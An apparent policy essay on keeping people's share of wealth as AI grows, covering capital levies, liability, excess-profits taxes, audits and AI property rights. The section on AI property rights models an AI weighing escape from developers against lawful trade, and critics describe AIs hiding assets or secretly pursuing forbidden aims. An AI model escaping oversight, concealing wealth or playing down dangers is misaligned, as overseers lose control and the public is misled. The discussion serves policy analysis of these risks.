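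Suppose the AI's capital is worth $1,000 billion and would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% tax raises $48 billion in the first year, and a 20% tax raises $240 billion. But the capital shrinks by 4% a year under the 20% tax and grows by about 15% a year under the 4% tax. The lower tax raises more by the tenth year, and twenty years after the start it raises about $810 billion a year, compared with $106 billion from the higher tax.

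The 4% applies to the capital itself, so if the capital earned only 5% a year, the tax would take over 80% of the income. The rate also depends on how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. With another common assumption about this and capital that grows by 20% a year, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%. In all versions, the AI pays the tax, whereas a real owner of everything would surely hide assets or lobby against it.

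### A 1% levy on an owner that never spends

A much lower tax than that would be enough for people just to keep their share of capital, even against a non-human owner that earns the same return and consumes nothing. If the two start with equal wealth and people consume 1% of theirs a year, then without a tax their share falls from 50% to 27% in a century.

Now suppose the government takes 1% of the owner's wealth at the start of each year and gives it to people, who then consume 1% of everything they have. If people hold H and the owner holds A, and r is the return, the ratio between them a year later is

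0.99(H + 0.01A)(1 + r) / 0.99A(1 + r) = H/A + 0.01

The levy takes 1% of the owner's wealth each year, matching the 1% of their own wealth that people consume. That alone would keep the ratio of people's capital to the owner's steady. Because people also receive the money, the ratio rises by 0.01 a year. After a century it has gone from 1 to 2, and people hold 67% of the capital. If they had started with 1% of the capital, they would hold about half. If they spent the whole levy every year on top of their usual 1%, their share would not change.

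A levy collects less than its stated rate if the owner can hide assets. The table shows where people's share ends up if the owner always hides the same fraction of its wealth.

| Part of the owner's wealth that the levy reaches | Where people's share settles |
|---|---|
| All of it | Rises towards 100% |
| Half | About 50% |
| A tenth | About 10% |
| None | Falls towards 0% |

The levy would also have to be higher if the owner were a better investor. If the owner earned 10% a year and people earned 5%, keeping people at half would take a levy of about 2.8%.

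A government could look for evasion by comparing an owner's declared wealth with the electricity, chips and land the owner uses. Wealth that has moved abroad is harder to tax, and countries struggle to act together. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on profits wherever they operate. But in June 2025 the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from central parts of the scheme.

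Owners might also accept a basic income but fight over how fast it grows. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that they would lobby for it to rise more slowly than their own income. If the payment started at 20% of output and rose by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, it would fall to about 2% of output after thirty years. People would be 80% richer and might not notice that their share had shrunk.

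### Making harm cost money

Sharing out profits doesn't change how firms earn them. A public fund that owned a tenth of an arms maker would also gain from a war.

**Liability** makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million safety system would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so the system is worth buying. But a company with assets of $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million and it doesn't buy the system. Governments can correct this by requiring the company to carry insurance for the full $1 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year without the safety system, and much less with it.

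Liability has a mixed record, mainly because it is slow and firms can run out of money. The American asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 as it faced thousands of claims, many from people who had breathed in the fibres decades earlier. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court cut that to about $500 million in 2008. Software that runs companies could move the assets out of one and start another in an afternoon, so it is a bad sign when a company running a dangerous business has few assets and no insurance.

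**A tax equal to the damage** doesn't require victims to sue. A $15 million charge for the damage downstream would exceed the $10 million the chemical company gained by dumping its waste. Firms and shoppers respond to such taxes. When Ireland began charging 15 cents for a plastic shopping bag in 2002, use of the bags fell by about 90%. But damage is hard to price, and a firm has an incentive to argue for a low figure. If revenue from the tax keeps rising while the river stays dirty, the tax is probably too low.

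O'Neill and colleagues propose taxes of this kind on AI that uses a lot of resources, along with caps, such as a limit on data centres' energy use. A cap is more reliable when the buyer is very rich. Suppose farmers need 60 of the 100 units of water in a river. A tax might hold data centres to 40 units this year but fail next year, when they can afford five times as much. A cap of 40 units would hold however rich they became, unless they persuaded someone to raise it.

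These safeguards do little about war, because the government that orders the shells would also have to tax them, and it won't normally charge the manufacturer for homes destroyed in an enemy town.

**Excess-profits taxes** reduce what suppliers earn from a war without restricting the war itself. Britain taxed companies' profits above their pre-war level at 50% from 1915, 80% by 1917 and 100% from 1940. The United States' rate reached 95% during the Second World War. Suppose a company that earned $10 million a year before a war earns $60 million during it. An 80% tax takes $40 million of the extra $50 million, which leaves the company with $20 million, twice its pre-war profit.

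A 100% tax would take all the extra profit but would also remove any reason to control costs. At 80%, $1 million of unnecessary advertising costs the owners only $200,000, and at 100% it costs them nothing. Britain promised in 1941 to refund a fifth of the tax after the war, partly to give companies a reason to be efficient. Sharp increases in an arms maker's salaries and advertising would be worth auditing. Companies can also reduce their tax by inflating the baseline used to calculate extra profit. During the First World War, the United States allowed companies a normal return on the capital they had invested, so a company that exaggerated its capital paid less tax.

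These taxes weaken the motive to promote a war. A company that stands to gain $100 million from a war wouldn't spend $50 million on lobbying if it could keep only $20 million. But a tax that applies only in wartime misses the profits companies make when frightened governments rearm in peacetime.

### Paying suppliers for what they do for people

Some firms do people little good without breaking any rule a court would recognize. Edelman and colleagues suggest changing what such firms get paid for. An AI system would act as an intermediary for a large group of customers, find out what they value, and pay each supplier according to how much it had helped them.

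A gym with 10,000 members who each pay $50 a month takes in $6 million a year whether or not they turn up, and it may even prefer that they don't. An intermediary acting for all 10,000 could offer the gym $3 million, plus up to $5 million depending on how many were healthier after two years, by standards the members had chosen. No single member could negotiate that deal or afford to measure the result.

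The gym would then have a reason to game the measurement. It could recruit people who were about to get fit anyway, or coach its members on the questionnaire. The intermediary could respond by making some randomly chosen applicants wait a year and comparing them with those who joined at once. If scores went up while members slept no better and saw their doctors just as often, the gym would probably be improving little besides the scores. Edelman and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to measure something like friendship without inviting manipulation, and who should bear the risk when results take years. It is also much harder to tell how much a news service or an AI companion has helped someone than how much a gym has.

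Another proposed safeguard is a higher tax on activity that is detached from people's well-being or works against it. Such a tax can push the activity elsewhere. Sweden began taxing share trading in 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. By 1990, about half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London, and the government abolished the tax in 1991. This kind of tax may work better on products that people use where they live, such as gambling machines, than on trades that a computer can make anywhere.

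### Giving owners back control of their firms

Owners who can't tell what their company is doing need **an audit** that doesn't rely on the company's word. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly in Philippine bank accounts, probably didn't exist. Its auditors had approved its accounts for years, though asking the banks directly would have exposed the problem. An auditor who never finds anything wrong at a large company may not be checking carefully. Small enough deviations can still escape inspection, as in Ely and Szentes's model, so owners also need the power to correct what an auditor misses.

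**Shareholder votes** let owners tell managers what they want besides money. In 2021 a small investment fund called Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the board after arguing that the company was unprepared for a shift away from oil. It succeeded because the largest fund managers voted with it. Two years later ExxonMobil agreed to buy another oil producer for about $60 billion. So votes can change who sits on a board without changing much else. Many shareholder resolutions in the United States are only advisory, so owners can use them to state what they want but not to force the board to act.

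Public funds can bring citizens' values into these decisions. The Jerusalem Post reports that a 2026 budget deal between three Norwegian parties asks the government to press the central bank, which manages the oil fund, over compliance with the Genocide Convention. If the fund sells its shares in a company in response, it stops profiting from that company. But someone else then owns the shares, so the company carries on unless losing a large investor hurts it.

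**Agreements between competitors** would let boards check their AI more carefully without falling behind. If competition law prevents such agreements, as Critch feared, a government could require weekly reviews of every firm. For firms in different countries, governments would have to agree with each other.

Some such agreements have worked. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Weekly AI reviews would be harder to verify, because outsiders can't check what happens inside a data centre as easily as they can sample the atmosphere.

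The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a less encouraging example. It limited battleships, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead, and Japan later withdrew from the system. If governments agreed to limit unsupervised AI in factories, the race might likewise move to laboratories or armies. A sudden burst of investment in whatever the agreement leaves out would be a warning sign.

### Banning machine owners or giving them rights

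If the worry is that non-human owners will slowly accumulate everything, the simplest safeguard is to forbid machines to own anything. As long as every asset has a human owner, people's share of capital can't fall, however patient or clever the machines are. A ban is also easier to undo than a decision to grant machines property rights. If the ban turns out to be a mistake, a legislature can lift it, but AI systems that had already become rich could hire lobbyists to keep what they had.

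The ban works only if governments can tell who really owns things. An AI could pay a person to hold assets for it, or use a company like Bayern's, whose members can never act. Tax offices might notice people with modest incomes who hold fortunes they can't explain and never spend. If the ban drove ownership into hiding, a levy would also be harder to collect.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose nearly the opposite. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, because they expect this to make people safer. Their argument concerns AI systems that have goals of their own and can plan, but aren't powerful enough to take over. Developers may shut down or retrain such a system if they discover its goals, so it gains nothing by being honest if it has no lawful way to pursue them. If it could earn and spend money, it would have something to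 lose.

Suppose an AI values what it could achieve after escaping at 300, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. The attempt is then worth 30 to it, so it tries to escape if obeying people brings it nothing, but stays if it can achieve 100 by working and trading lawfully. Supporters add that the rights would cost people little if AI systems turned out to share human goals, since those systems could give their earnings away.

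Critics reply that the AI in this example behaves well only because it is weak. If its chance of escape rises to 50%, the attempt is worth 150 and it leaves, taking any wealth it has saved. They also deny that secrecy comes from a lack of rights, because any AI that wants something people forbid has a reason to look for hidden ways to get it, whatever rights it has. An AI allowed to own property might still gain from secretly releasing a disease that doesn't affect machines. If developers could build AI that didn't want to do that, they could presumably also build AI that didn't want to own property.

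Supporters answer that people also want different things and mostly trade peacefully. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars come from failures to bargain and not just from conflicting aims. Critics reply that bargaining with someone who can hurt you and no longer needs you may amount to giving in to extortion. They seem right about the long run, when people would have little left to offer. Their argument is less persuasive for the next few years, when an AI might gain much more from people's cooperation than from a risky escape.

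Property rights would also let an AI accumulate wealth patiently until it owned nearly everything, without breaking any law. A government that granted the rights would therefore want the levy as well. Machine ownership might be tolerable with the levy, which is easier to collect on declared wealth than on hidden wealth. Without the levy, the ban looks safer, even if some machine ownership escapes it. In either case, governments could first try something small, such as letting an AI direct a capped sum towards a goal it had openly stated, to see whether it became more honest.

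### Who would make the safeguards stick

Each of these measures needs a government willing to enforce it against rich owners, and those owners can spend money to persuade it not to. O'Neill and colleagues point out that redistributing income leaves differences in wealth, and so in power, unchanged.

The best-known evidence that wealth already decides policy is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with what people at different income levels had told pollsters they wanted. Once they accounted for the wishes of the affluent and of organized interest groups, those of the average citizen had almost no separate effect on whether a change was adopted.

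Other political scientists reanalyzed the same data and found that rich and middle-income Americans had agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. But the polls mostly concerned a society in which both groups paid taxes and most people worked. If most people lived on a levy paid by a few owners, its size would probably be the main political question, and the two groups would be on opposite sides.

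Governments have made large changes before as their economies changed, which is somewhat reassuring. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists several, including the welfare state in the late nineteenth century and modern income tax in the early twentieth, though some came late. But part of the reason for these changes may not last. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that taxes on the rich rose much more in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War than in countries that didn't. They think voters found it unfair to conscript poor men while the rich made money at home. If machines replaced conscripts, nobody could make that argument for taxing the rich.

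Tom Davidson is more confident that governments could act. Like Shulman, he expects the few leaders who matter to reach a deal if truthful AI advisers warn them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he adds that these leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, which would make it easier to punish anyone who broke the deal. A slow loss of control would also give them time to see what was happening.

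Davidson also describes how this could go wrong. People might prefer AI systems that play down the danger, companies would sell them those systems, and anyone who warned of the danger would seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life. The public would then stop asking for the safeguards, without anyone having to bribe a legislator.

Even if a few leaders did act, they might protect only themselves. Davidson thinks power is much more likely to become concentrated in a small group than to be lost by all humans. A president and a dozen chief executives could keep firm control of AI and still let everyone else's dividend dwindle. Their ability to act is therefore good evidence that machines won't take over the economy, but weak evidence that ordinary people would get a share of it.

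Governments may stop needing people's work and votes, which is a reason to create public funds and levies before then and to make them hard to reverse. Shares held in each citizen's name would probably be harder to take away than a payment that legislators set every year. Alaska's experience also suggests that stronger protection helps, since the part of its fund that the constitution protects has lasted better than the dividend. But Alaska's legislators respect that protection partly because judges, state employees and voters would resist if they didn't. If software did the employees' work, fewer people could stop whoever controlled it from ignoring the constitution.
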